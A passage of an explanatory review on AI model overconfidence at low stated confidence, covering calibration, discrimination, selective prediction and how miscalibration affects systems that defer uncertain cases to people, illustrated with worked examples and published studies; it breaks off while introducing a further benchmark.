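# Model Overconfidence at Low Certainty and Its Consequences for Deferral

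## Confidence, calibration and deferral

Many AI systems assign each answer a probability of being right. They give the answer if the probability is high, and withhold it or pass the case to a person if it is low. The low end of the scale matters because that is where the system chooses between answering and getting help. Some studies find that AI models most overstate their chance of being right when they are least sure. Assessing that claim, and how it would affect these systems, requires a few terms from statistics and machine learning.

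A prescription pilot in Utah is a simple example of the arrangement. Since January 2026, residents have been able to ask Doctronic's chatbot to renew a doctor's prescription. The chatbot asks about the patient's medical history and checks a national pharmacy database. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), it can renew the prescription if it finds no issues, and otherwise it transfers the patient to a doctor. During the first phase, a licensed practitioner must still authorize every request under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Early figures in ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot's renewal recommendations* show that the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician, for reasons such as the need for new lab work.

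A programmer can write a rule that defers a case for a reason like missing lab work. For most questions people ask an AI model, no such rule exists, so the designer uses the model's own confidence estimate. For example, the model might answer when its confidence is 90% or above and refer the rest.

### Where the number comes from

A *confidence score* is any number that serves to judge how likely an answer is to be right. Four kinds are common.

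- **Stated confidence** is the probability of being right that a model gives in words or numbers when someone asks for it, such as "about 80%".
- **Token probability** comes from the way a language model writes. It produces text in small pieces called tokens and computes a probability for every candidate at each step, so the probabilities of the tokens in its answer are available without asking.
- **Agreement between repeated samples** is the share of attempts that end in the same answer when someone puts the same question to the model several times. If eight attempts out of ten agree, the score is 0.8.
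- **A trained probe** is a small separate network that reads the model's internal activity and predicts whether the answer will be right. Its makers train it on questions whose answers they already know.

Each measure has weaknesses. An answer can be worded in many ways, so the probability of a single wording may be low even when the model strongly favors the answer. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add in *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* that later training and the method of picking tokens often skew these probabilities. Agreement between samples is coarse, because ten samples allow only steps of 0.1. A probe needs access to the model's internals, but it can be very small. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) trained a probe with two layers and roughly 10,000 parameters, compared with billions in the models it reads. It gives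 a score at every token while the model is still writing.

Hu and colleagues also separate confidence from uncertainty. Confidence is about one particular answer, while uncertainty is about how the model's probability is spread over all possible answers. A model that gives its answer a probability of 50% has the same confidence whether the other half is on a single rival or spread over forty, but its uncertainty differs between the two cases.

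### Calibration

A confidence score is *calibrated* when it agrees with accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the standard illustration: of 100 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, for every value $p$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Pr(\text{answer is right} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

Calibration describes groups of answers: when a calibrated model is 70% confident, it is wrong 30% of the time. The definition also assumes that someone can grade each answer as right or wrong, which is easy for arithmetic and much harder for an essay. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a single right-or-wrong label leaves out important nuances in an open-ended reply.

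No finite test can check the equation at every $p$, so researchers sort answers into bins by confidence and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A plot of accuracy against confidence for each bin is called a *reliability diagram*, which *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-the-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (2022) traces to Murphy and Winkler in 1977. A perfectly calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal. Points below it indicate overconfidence, and points above it indicate underconfidence.

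A reliability diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds, as Guo and colleagues warn, so a bin with a dozen answers looks as reliable as one with a thousand. This is a particular problem for models that seldom report low confidence, because their low-confidence bins hold few answers. Giving each bin the same number of answers avoids the problem, but bins then span a wide range of confidence where answers are scarce.

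Two summary numbers come out of the same comparison. The *overconfidence gap* is mean confidence minus accuracy on a set of answers. It is positive when the model is overconfident and negative when it is underconfident. *Expected calibration error* (ECE) is the average distance between confidence and accuracy across the bins, with larger bins counting for more:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_m - \text{confidence}_m\bigr|$$

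Here $M$ is the number of bins, $n_m$ is the number of answers in bin $m$, and $n$ is the total number of answers. The absolute value removes the sign, which would show whether confidence was too high or too low. As an example, four hypothetical models each answer 200 questions, 100 at 60% confidence and 100 at 90%.

| Imaginary model | Right at 60% confidence | Right at 90% confidence | Overall overconfidence gap | ECE |
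|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident throughout | 50 of 100 | 80 of 100 | +10 points | 10 points |
| Underconfident throughout | 70 of 100 | 100 of 100 | −10 points | 10 points |
| Overconfident when unsure | 50 of 100 | 100 of 100 | 0 | 10 points |
| Overconfident when sure | 70 of 100 | 80 of 100 | 0 | 10 points |

All four models have the same ECE. The overall gap differs between the top two rows but is zero for the bottom two, where the errors in the two bins cancel. Only the model that is overconfident when unsure shows the pattern at issue, and neither summary number identifies it. Identifying it requires the signed gap in each bin.

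### Discrimination

A calibrated confidence score may still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. *Discrimination* is how well the score ranks right answers above wrong ones, regardless of its scale. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the share of such bets that win, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is a perfect ranking.

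The last two models in the table have the same accuracy (150 right out of 200), overall gap and ECE, but their rankings differ widely.

For the model that is overconfident when unsure, all 50 wrong answers have 60% confidence. Each ranks below the 100 right answers at 90% and ties with the 50 right answers at 60%. Ties count as half, so AUROC is (100 + 25) / 150, or about 0.83. The model that is overconfident when sure has 30 wrong answers at 60% and 20 at 90%. It has 7,500 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, and the right answer ranks higher in 2,400, ties in 3,700 and ranks lower in 1,400. Its AUROC is therefore about 0.57, only slightly above the 0.5 expected by chance.

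In this example, the model that is overconfident at low certainty ranks its answers better because its accuracy falls faster than its confidence. Its low scores separate errors from correct answers clearly, even though those scores are too high. Overconfidence at low certainty can also occur with poor ranking, if the model gives guesses and solid answers nearly the same score.

Relabeling the scores repairs calibration but not discrimination. Suppose an engineer takes the model that is overconfident when unsure and changes every 60% to 50% and every 90% to 100%. Its ECE drops to zero, but its AUROC stays at 0.83 because the order of the answers has not changed. Relabeling can also calibrate the model that is overconfident when sure (60% becomes 70%, and 90% becomes 80%), and its AUROC stays at 0.57. *Regularising Deep Networks with Deep Generative Models* (2019) gives an extreme case, in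 which a classifier that guesses at random on a test with equal numbers of each class can reach an ECE near zero. Its confidence is calibrated but doesn't help separate right answers from wrong ones. Some measures, such as the Brier score (the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome), reward both calibration and discrimination.

### Answering only above a threshold

*Selective prediction* means answering only when a confidence score passes a threshold. Two quantities describe the result. *Coverage* is the share of questions that the system answers, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those it answers. If $g(x)$ is 1 when the system answers question $x$ and 0 when it does not, then

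$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\text{error}(x)\,g(x)]}{\text{coverage}}.$$

As a rough illustration, coverage in the Utah pilot would be 72%. The reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals, so selective risk would be about 9% if every disagreement counts as an error by the system. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* cautions that the sample is small and that the company's physicians supplied the data. The 9% can be estimated only because physicians checked the cases that the system would have handled alone.

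Raising the threshold usually lowers both coverage and risk, and plotting one against the other for every possible threshold gives the *risk-coverage curve*. How far the risk falls depends on discrimination. With a threshold of 90%, the last two imaginary models each answer 100 of the 200 questions, a coverage of 50%. The model that is overconfident when unsure then makes no errors, while the model that is overconfident when sure still gets 20% wrong, compared with 25% with no threshold. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) similarly point out that a model that chooses between solving a question and delegating it can delegate the right number of questions but the wrong ones.

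Calibration matters when the operator means the threshold as a literal probability. Suppose an operator sets the threshold at 55% because they want an answer only if it is at least 55% likely to be right. That figure would depend on how much worse a wrong answer is than a referral. The model that is overconfident when unsure then answers everything, including 100 questions on which it is right half the time, because it assigns 60% confidence to each of them. If the operator had instead asked for the least confident half of the questions to go to a person, the inflated 60% would have done no harm.

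This partly explains why researchers disagree about which measure to prefer. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* argues that AUROC is harder to interpret and less useful for deployment. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) relies on AUROC because stated confidence often has the wrong scale. Both positions are defensible, because a distorted scale is tolerable in a system that only ranks its cases but unacceptable in one that reads a score as a probability.

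The idea is much older than language models. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters blurred by wear and noise, and asked how to minimize the error rate for a given rejection rate. In *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), he described the best rule for rejecting and derived a general relation between errors and rejections. Declining to classify an input became known as the reject option. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) described the trade-off in the terms now used, risk and coverage. They criticized most earlier work for adding rejection to particular learning methods without asking what the best achievable trade-off was. They also noted that a system can reach zero risk by rejecting everything, so a risk figure means little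 unless coverage is reported with it.

### Abstaining, deferring and escalating

Systems handle cases that fall below the threshold in different ways, each with its own name. *Abstention* means declining to answer, which leaves the question open and forgoes whatever the answer would have been worth. *Deferral* passes the decision to another decider, usually a person. The question then gets an answer, but the result depends on how many cases that person receives and how good they are at them. *Escalation* means that an agent (an AI system that carries out a task over many steps) stops partway through to ask a person.

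Published usage of these terms is looser. Davidov and colleagues treat deferral to a human expert or a stronger model as one form of abstention. In reports on the Utah pilot, the system "escalates" cases to physicians, although by the definitions here a chatbot that hands over the whole request is deferring.

The timing of the decision also matters. Davidov and colleagues describe how a system can decide whether to defer from the question alone, after producing a full answer, or at some point in between. Deciding from the question avoids generating an answer nobody will use, but the question often gives little indication of where the reasoning will go wrong. A full answer gives the system more to judge, but by then it has already done all the computation.

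An agent must choose at every step whether to continue or defer, and it may already have sent messages or changed files before it stops. Hu and colleagues stress that a misjudged decision early in a task affects everything after it. If an agent is too confident in a shaky plan at its third step and doesn't ask for help until its thirtieth, the person it asks will have much more to undo.

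## Three meanings of "least certain"

The claim that AI models are most overconfident when they are least certain can mean three things. The model may report low confidence. The task may be hard, so that the model's true chance of being right is low whatever it reports. Or the input may be unfamiliar or incomplete, so that the model lacks something it needs. These conditions often occur together, but a finding about one may not hold for the others.

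### Low confidence, hard tasks and missing information

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies low reported confidence. The researchers put 10,000 yes-or-no questions to five language models, asked for a confidence with each answer, and compared accuracy across levels of stated confidence. In four of the five models, the overconfidence gap grew as stated confidence fell. To explain this, the researchers turn to missing information, suggesting that a model cannot detect which facts its training data lacked. That may be true, but they sorted the answers by confidence and did not measure which facts were missing.

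*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) studies hard tasks. Its LifeEval test gives a model a person's sex and minimum age and asks it to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the real probability for any guess, so the researchers can set the difficulty independently of the models' performance. The models were overconfident at the one-year margin and underconfident at the twenty-year margin. Psychologists use the term *hard-easy effect* for this pattern of overconfidence on hard tasks and less overconfidence, or underconfidence, on easy ones.

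Few tasks have known probabilities like those in a life table, so researchers usually estimate difficulty from how many solvers fail. The result depends on who the solvers are. *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?* (Bao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the failure rate of eight language models on two sets of mathematics problems. The rank correlation between that failure rate and difficulty for humans was only 0.35 on one set and 0.54 on the other, where 1 would mean the same ordering.

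In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) studied missing information by asking five models 142 factual questions in two versions, one complete and one without its main reference. A question about Geronimo's tribe, for example, became a question about the tribe of "this chief". The models asked for clarification or declined on about a third of the incomplete questions. When they did answer, they were wrong 52.0% of the time, compared with 39.1% on the complete versions. They hedged 27.3% of their wrong answers to incomplete questions and 22.3% of those to complete ones, a difference that could easily be chance.

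Models can sometimes answer a question from incomplete input. In *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, Li, Shung and Stadie (2026) gave models the same medical case with different parts of the evidence, such as the history alone or the history plus imaging, and counted how often the models answered correctly with each. They note that a model can sometimes fill a gap with prior knowledge, so the same evidence may be enough for one model and too little for another.

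Many papers instead divide uncertainty into *aleatoric* (noise or ambiguity in the task itself) and *epistemic* (the model's lack of knowledge). *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) treats the division as useful in practice because an ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while a missing fact calls for a search or a deferral. But *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) shows that published definitions of epistemic uncertainty conflict so sharply that, in the same situation, it can be maximal under one and minimal under another. The three plainer meanings do not require choosing among these definitions.

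### What a deferral system can observe

A deferral system can observe only the confidence score when it decides whether to defer. Measuring difficulty requires grading answers against the correct answer, which Li and colleagues point out is "unavailable at decision time".

A system can try to estimate difficulty or missing information. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When Not to Answer*, trained probes to detect when a question lacks information. Probes trained on one set of mathematics questions reached an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.97 on others. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, trained probes that predict a model's success before it writes anything, with an AUROC above 0.7 in most of their settings. Such estimates give the system more information, but not the true difficulty. When the system uses one to judge whether an answer is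 likely to be right, the estimate becomes a confidence score with its own errors.

Those errors can be large. Bao and colleagues compared four signals from a single model with the failure rate of the other models and found average correlations between 0.24 and 0.57. One signal was how consistently the model answered seven rewordings of a problem. On an equation that seven of the eight models solved, Qwen3-8B gave the same answer to every rewording, which suggests full confidence, but it got the original wording wrong. On a problem that three-quarters of the models failed, it got the original right but gave inconsistent answers to the rewordings.

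A model's own report can move in the wrong direction. In *Wrong and More Confident*, Akimitsu (2026) added an irrelevant passage to each of sixty graduate economics problems. Accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points across 38 models, yet on average the models rated the altered problems as easier than the originals. The models rated difficulty, not their probability of being right, but a system that deferred the problems its model rated hardest would have tended to defer the originals, which the models answered more accurately.

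### One set of answers, two opposite patterns

The choice of meaning can reverse a result. Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions with 90% accuracy and 100 hard questions with 50% accuracy. It states 90% confidence on 80 of the easy questions and 50 of the hard ones, and 60% confidence on the rest. For both easy and hard questions, accuracy is the same at both confidence levels.

| | Right at 90% confidence | Right at 60% confidence | Mean confidence | Accuracy | Overconfidence gap |
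|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 84% | 90% | −6 points |
| Hard questions | 25 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 75% | 50% | +25 points |
| All questions | 97 of 130 | 43 of 70 | 79.5% | 70% | +9.5 points |

One way to sort these answers is by difficulty, as in the first two rows. The model is underconfident by 6 points on easy questions and overconfident by 25 on hard ones, so its calibration is worse on hard questions.

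When answers are sorted by stated confidence, the model is right on 97 of the 130 it gives at 90% confidence, or 74.6%, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is +15.4 points. At 60% confidence it is right on 43 of 70, or 61.4%, so the gap is −1.4 points and the model is almost perfectly calibrated. Sorted this way, the model's calibration is worst where its stated confidence is highest.

Both calculations are correct. The results differ because confidence is only a rough guide to difficulty. Mean confidence falls by 9 points from the easy questions to the hard ones, while accuracy falls by 40, which leaves a large gap between confidence and accuracy on the hard questions. But 50 hard questions are in the 90% column, where they lower accuracy, and 20 easy questions are in the 60% column, where they raise it. A deferral system can use only the confidence columns to decide which questions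 to defer.

Studies of people show the same discrepancy. In *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed experiments in which people answered two-choice general knowledge questions and rated their confidence. When they plotted the overconfidence gap against accuracy, it fell by 0.72 points for each extra point of accuracy on questions that experimenters had picked, and by 0.53 on questions drawn at random from a defined population. When they plotted it against mean confidence, neither slope differed significantly from zero.

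Juslin and colleagues also show how sorting by observed accuracy can create a hard-easy effect even when nobody is miscalibrated. For example, four groups of questions might each have a true accuracy of 75% and a mean confidence of 75%. By luck, people score 80% on two groups and 70% on the others. The "easy" groups now show a gap of −5 points and the "hard" ones +5, because the same luck affects both the measure of difficulty and the gap. LifeEval avoids this by using life tables to determine difficulty.

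In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalyzed three studies and found both overconfidence and underconfidence in the same data, depending on the method of analysis. They used a model to show that random error in people's reports can produce both results. Harvey (1997) objected that researchers who explain overconfidence as this kind of statistical artifact seem to use the word for something quite different from what cognitive psychologists had set out to explain. His objection is another reason to state how the data were sorted before reporting a gap between confidence and accuracy.

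### Why wrong answers always look overconfident

A third way is to sort answers by outcome, into right and wrong. This cannot measure overconfidence. Accuracy among wrong answers is zero by definition, so their overconfidence gap equals their mean confidence, and any confidence above zero looks excessive. Right answers look underconfident whenever confidence is below 100%, because their accuracy is 100% by definition.

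Even a perfectly calibrated model fails this test. If it answers 1,000 questions, each at 90% confidence, it gets 100 wrong and is highly confident in all of those mistakes.

Figures of this kind are common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), an audit of question-answering agents from six AI labs, reports that 120 of 167 wrong answers (72%) had a stated confidence of 80 or above. Under a provisional rescoring of disputed answers, the share fell to about 50%, and the audit warns against quoting either number without stating how answers were scored and which population it covers. The figure shows that a user will meet confident errors, but not whether the confidence was too high. That depends on how many answers at the same confidence were right, which the audit examines separately by comparing confidence with accuracy within each confidence range.

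Weather and economic forecasters know the problem as the *forecaster's dilemma*. In *Forecaster's Dilemma*, Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015) simulated a forecast that made the best use of the available information and a deliberately bad one that was always 2.5 units higher. Over all cases, the good forecast had a mean squared error of 0.67 and the bad one 6.96. Among only the highest 5% of outcomes, the bad forecast had the lower error, 1.61 compared with 2.12. They recommend sorting cases by the forecast rather than by the outcome. Tichy (2023) recommends the same in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, using supermarket sales as the example.

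Comparing right answers with wrong ones is still a valid way to measure discrimination. Sadi and colleagues found no hedge in 75.3% of wrong answers and 88.9% of right ones. Comparing hedged answers with unhedged ones is more useful to someone reading an answer. Hedged answers were wrong 64.0% of the time and unhedged answers 40.2%. The hedge therefore gives some information about whether an answer is right, though its AUROC was only 0.56.

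### The argument about deferral

The worry about deferral rests on three premises:

1. A model's overconfidence grows as its certainty falls.
2. The confidence score itself is worse at low certainty, in that it separates right answers from wrong ones poorly there, and not merely on the wrong scale.
3. Deferral depends on the score in that range.

If all three hold, deferral fails where it is most needed.

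For a deferral system, premise 1 has to be about reported confidence. It can be tested with the *confidence gradient*, the slope of accuracy against confidence. The overconfidence gap grows as confidence falls only if the gradient is above 1, so a gradient at or below 1 would refute the premise. Overconfidence on hard tasks is not enough to support it. In the 200-question example, the gap on hard questions is 25 points, but accuracy falls by only 13.2 points as confidence falls by 30. That is a gradient of 0.44, so the gap shrinks as confidence falls.

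Premise 2 would be false if low scores still ranked answers well. Suppose a model is right 50% of the time when it reports 70% confidence and 30% of the time when it reports 60%. Both confidence scores are far too high, but they are in the right order, so relabeling them as 50% and 30% would fix the problem. Better support for the premise would be a result like the one in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026), where four model families gave higher confidence to fabrications than to correct answers, with an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36. However, that result covers the whole range of confidence, so it does not show that the ranking is worse at the low end.

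The first two premises are also in tension, because the ranking improves when accuracy falls faster than confidence, as it did for the imaginary model that was overconfident when unsure. Sun and colleagues measured a gradient of 2.57 for GPT-4o, meaning that its accuracy fell by about 26 points for every 10-point fall in its confidence. This is evidence for premise 1 but, if anything, against premise 2.

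Whether premise 3 is true depends on how the operator sets up the system. It is false if every distorted score falls on the same side of the threshold as the correct score would. For example, a system that defers every case below 90% confidence will defer a case whether the model reports 60% or the correct 50%. The premise is also false if something other than confidence triggers deferral, such as a rule about missing lab work.

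Describing deferral as "most needed" on the hardest questions also assumes that those questions gain most from it. Bao and colleagues sorted 200 questions into four bands of difficulty and compared two weaker models with a stronger one. Switching to the stronger model raised accuracy by 46 points in the second-hardest band but by only 33 in the hardest, where the stronger model often failed too.

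Refuting the argument would not show that deferral works. Premise 1 is false in the 200-question example, because the model is nearly calibrated when it reports 60%. Yet a system that deferred every question below 75% confidence would still answer 50 hard questions at 90% confidence and get 25 wrong.

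## Overconfidence at different levels of stated confidence

The most direct evidence that models are most overconfident at low stated confidence comes from a 10,000-question experiment by Sun and colleagues. Its main result holds for the three most accurate models tested, but only over a narrow range of confidence, and it weakens when confidence is computed differently. Tests of models from 2026 show a similar pattern in some settings and the opposite in others.

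### Five models and 10,000 questions

To get questions that were unlikely to have appeared in the models' training data, Sun and colleagues used logical rules to derive new facts from Wikidata, a database of linked facts. For example, the fact that Richard Brautigan influenced Haruki Murakami follows from an entry listing Brautigan as one of Murakami's influences. GPT-4o then turned each derived fact into a question beginning "Is it true that". The questions covered ten subjects and five types of reasoning, with 2,000 questions of each type.

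The researchers tested three OpenAI models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4o and o1) and two small Meta models (Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.2 3B), all from 2022 to 2024. They prompted each model to think step by step, choose yes or no even if it was unsure, list the facts it had used, and then give separate probabilities that its answer, the facts and its reasoning were correct.

| | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Overconfidence gap | Confidence gradient |
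|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 35% | 94% | +59 points | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 94% | +30 points | 2.57 |
| o1 | 73% | 95% | +22 points | 2.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63% | 86% | +23 points | 1.46 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 61% | 94% | +33 points | 0.67 |
| People (2,000 of the questions) | 66% | 70% | +4 points | 0.52 |

*The gaps come from unrounded figures, so some differ by a point from the columns beside them.*

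Mean confidence is almost useless for telling which model is more accurate. GPT-3.5 and o1 differ by 38 points in accuracy but by only about one point in mean confidence.

The gradient comes from a straight line fitted to each model's answers. For GPT-4o, the line gives 80% accuracy at full confidence, a gap of 20 points. At 90% confidence, accuracy is 2.57 × 10 = 25.7 points lower, or about 54%, so the gap is almost 36 points. The same calculation for o1 gives a gap of 14 points at full confidence and 32 at 90%.

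The asymmetry is much smaller for the other models. Llama 3.1's gap grows from 17 points to about 22 over the same range. GPT-3.5's grows from 57 to about 61, so it is badly overconfident at every confidence level. Llama 3.2's gap shrinks from 35 points to about 32.

### The comparison with people

In January 2025, the researchers recruited participants through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person answered ten questions from a subset of 2,000 that the researchers had checked by hand for ambiguity, and rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Participants earned $2 for finishing and could win a bonus of up to $3. They had the best chance of winning the bonus if they reported their confidence honestly. The main analysis covers 545 people.

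When people were completely sure, they were right 81% of the time, about as overconfident as GPT-4o at the same level. When they reported 50%, they were right 54% of the time, so they were slightly underconfident. The choice of questions does not explain the contrast with the models, because GPT-4o's gradient on the same 2,000 questions was 2.65 and o1's was 2.61.

The choice of participants doesn't explain people's good calibration either. The main sample leaves out 43 people who reported less than 50% confidence on at least half of their questions. Confidence below 50% makes little sense on a yes-or-no question, since it implies that the other answer is more likely. With those people included, average confidence was about 67% and accuracy about 65%, so people look even better calibrated.

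What differs most is how much of the scale people and models use. People's most common report was 50%, which they gave for nearly 35% of answers, and the standard deviation of their confidence was 20 points. GPT-4o's was less than 6. This matters because the slope of a fitted line depends on the spread of the values along its horizontal axis:

$$\text{gradient} \approx r \times \frac{\text{standard deviation of correctness}}{\text{standard deviation of confidence}}$$

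Here $r is the correlation between confidence and correctness, where correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. On the shared questions, the published fits imply an $r$ of about 0.30 for GPT-4o and 0.22 for people. GPT-4o's confidence was therefore only slightly more informative than people's, but it had less than a third of the spread, which accounts for most of the fivefold difference in gradient.

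GPT-4o was still overconfident if its stated confidence is taken literally, since the answers it gave with 90% confidence were right only slightly more than half the time. However, even the small drop from 100% to 90% was a strong warning that an answer might be wrong.

### What happens at 80%

"Low confidence" in this experiment means roughly 80% to 90%. GPT-4o's confidence averaged 94% with a standard deviation of 5 points, so very few of its answers fell below 80%. Sun and colleagues also weighted the fit toward confidence levels that the model used often, so the line mainly describes the upper end. The experiment cannot show what happens when a model reports 60%.

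Even at 80% stated confidence, the fitted line puts GPT-4o's accuracy at 29%, which is odd because random guessing on yes-or-no questions would give 50%. GPT-3.5 scored 35% over the whole test, so reversing all its answers would have raised its score to 65%.

One possible explanation is that "yes" and "no" are not correct equally often. Sun and colleagues do not report how often each is correct. Their method starts from true facts, and only the 2,000 negation questions are clearly built to produce false statements, so "yes" may be the right answer to most of the rest. A model that tends to say "no" when it doesn't recognize a name would then be wrong on most of the questions it finds unfamiliar.

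The mix of questions can change how overconfident a model appears, even when its behavior stays the same. Suppose a model is unsure about 100 questions, answers "no" to all of them and reports 80% confidence in each answer. If 80 of the true answers are "yes", the model is right 20% of the time and its confidence exceeds its accuracy by 60 points. If the true answers are evenly split, it is right 50% of the time and the gap is 30 points.

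If GPT-4o's true accuracy at 80% confidence were 50% instead of 29%, and its accuracy at full confidence stayed at 80%, its gradient would fall from 2.57 to 1.5, which is still above 1. A test with equal numbers of yes and no answers would show how much of the gradient depends on the balance between them.

Some of the study's other figures don't depend on the straight line. In a later experiment, people saw answers from GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1. Those answers were right about 78% of the time when the models' confidence was above 90%, and about 51% of the time when it was 90% or lower. Since confidence cannot exceed 100%, the gap between confidence and accuracy in the upper group is at most about 22 points. The gap in the lower group is larger if average confidence there was above 73%, and nearly all of the confidence levels the models reported were above 80%.

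This supports the claim that overconfidence was greater at the lower confidence level. It also suggests that accuracy fell to about chance, not far below it. However, the figures combine three models, and Llama 3.1 was less confident and less accurate than o1, so part of the difference between the two groups comes from differences between the models.

The fitted lines account for at most 8% of the variation in whether answers were right (R² = 0.08). This does not mean the gradients are wrong, because a narrow range of confidence can never account for much of that variation. Even a perfectly calibrated score with GPT-4o's spread would have an R² of only about 0.01. The low R² does show that stated confidence is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right.

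### Confidence in the facts and the reasoning

In the same prompt, Sun and colleagues asked the models how likely their facts and their reasoning were to be correct, then multiplied the two probabilities to get a second confidence score. GPT-4o, for instance, averaged 95% for its facts and 93% for its reasoning, and the product averaged 88%. Its confidence in the answer averaged 94% when it was asked directly.

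The product only approximates the probability of being right, because a yes-or-no answer can be correct by luck even if the reasoning is wrong, and errors in facts and reasoning may occur together. The product is still a useful check because it comes from the same responses to the same questions.

| | Gradient, confidence in the answer | Gradient, facts × reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.36 | 0.30 |
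| GPT-4o | 2.57 | 1.54 |
| o1 | 2.77 | 1.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 | 0.90 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.67 | 0.59 |

With this score, the gap grows as confidence falls for only two of the five models. For GPT-3.5 and Llama 3.1, the direction reverses.

For GPT-4o, the two scores correlate almost equally with correctness, at 0.27 and 0.26. But the product has a standard deviation of 8.3 points, compared with 5.3 for the direct answer. With nearly the same correlation, this wider spread makes the product's line flatter. The asymmetry therefore depends on both the model and how the researcher asks for confidence, so a finding about one confidence score may not apply to another.

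### Models from 2026

*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* tested six leading models in September 2026. Each model worked as an agent and answered each of 41 questions about invented financial documents three times. The folder held only the documents needed for the answer in one condition and the full collection, including irrelevant material, in the other. Combining the published figures for all six models gives the following gaps.

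| Stated confidence | Full folder: answers | Accuracy | Gap | Needed documents only: answers | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100 | 564 | 85% | +11 points | 649 | 89% | +8 points |
| 80–89 | 95 | 64% | +21 points | 54 | 61% | +24 points |
| 60–79 | 39 | 41% | +30 points | 26 | 65% | +7 points |
| Below 60 | 25 | 4% | +32 points | 2 | 100% | −57 points |

In both conditions, the gap between stated confidence and accuracy is at least 10 points larger when confidence is in the 80s than when it is in the 90s. Between these two bands, accuracy falls about twice as fast as confidence, which is close to what Sun and colleagues found for GPT-4o. Their test used yes-or-no questions, but this one does not, so an imbalance between yes and no answers cannot have produced the result here.

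Below a stated confidence of 80, the gap keeps growing when the model is given the full folder but nearly disappears when it is given only the needed documents. Few answers fall in this range, and they include repeated runs of the same question, so they are less informative than the same number of answers to separate questions would be.

The overall figures also combine two kinds of model. Anthropic's Fable 5, Zhipu's GLM-5.3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max used more of the confidence scale. Across both conditions, their answers in the 90s averaged 94% confidence and were right 93% of the time, which is almost perfect calibration. Their answers in the 80s averaged 85% confidence but were right only 63% of the time, a gap of about 22 points. The gap fell to about 13 points for answers between 60 and 79, so these models' overconfidence did not grow steadily as their confidence fell. Below 60, the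 gap rose again to about 25 points, though on only 20 answers.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol stated confidence below 90 in only 5 of 246 answers, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro did so in only 11 of 236. Their gaps in the top band were between 15 and 19 points, but they gave too few lower scores for a comparison.

These figures could change because the audit's grader rejected some correct answers for their wording. A provisional rescoring disproportionately removed high-confidence errors, but the audit does not report how many of the removed errors had stated confidence in the 80s and how many in the 90s. If most were in the 80s, the contrast between the two bands would shrink.

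A benchmark of mathematical proofs offers weaker support. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports the average distance between confidence and accuracy when models fill gaps in proofs. It was 12 points for GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3.1 and 13 for Claude Opus 4.5, but more than 40 for several older models. At Opus 4.5's highest level of confidence, the distance was 5 points, so it must have been larger on average at lower levels. Gemini-3.1's distance at its highest level was 12 points, the same as its average. These distances do not show whether the lower confidence scores were too high or too low.

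The clearest evidence against a general pattern comes from *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which tested 15 models on 200 unpublished four-option multiple-choice questions and asked for a probability with every answer. A quarter of the questions were practically unknowable, such as one about the color of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a given day.

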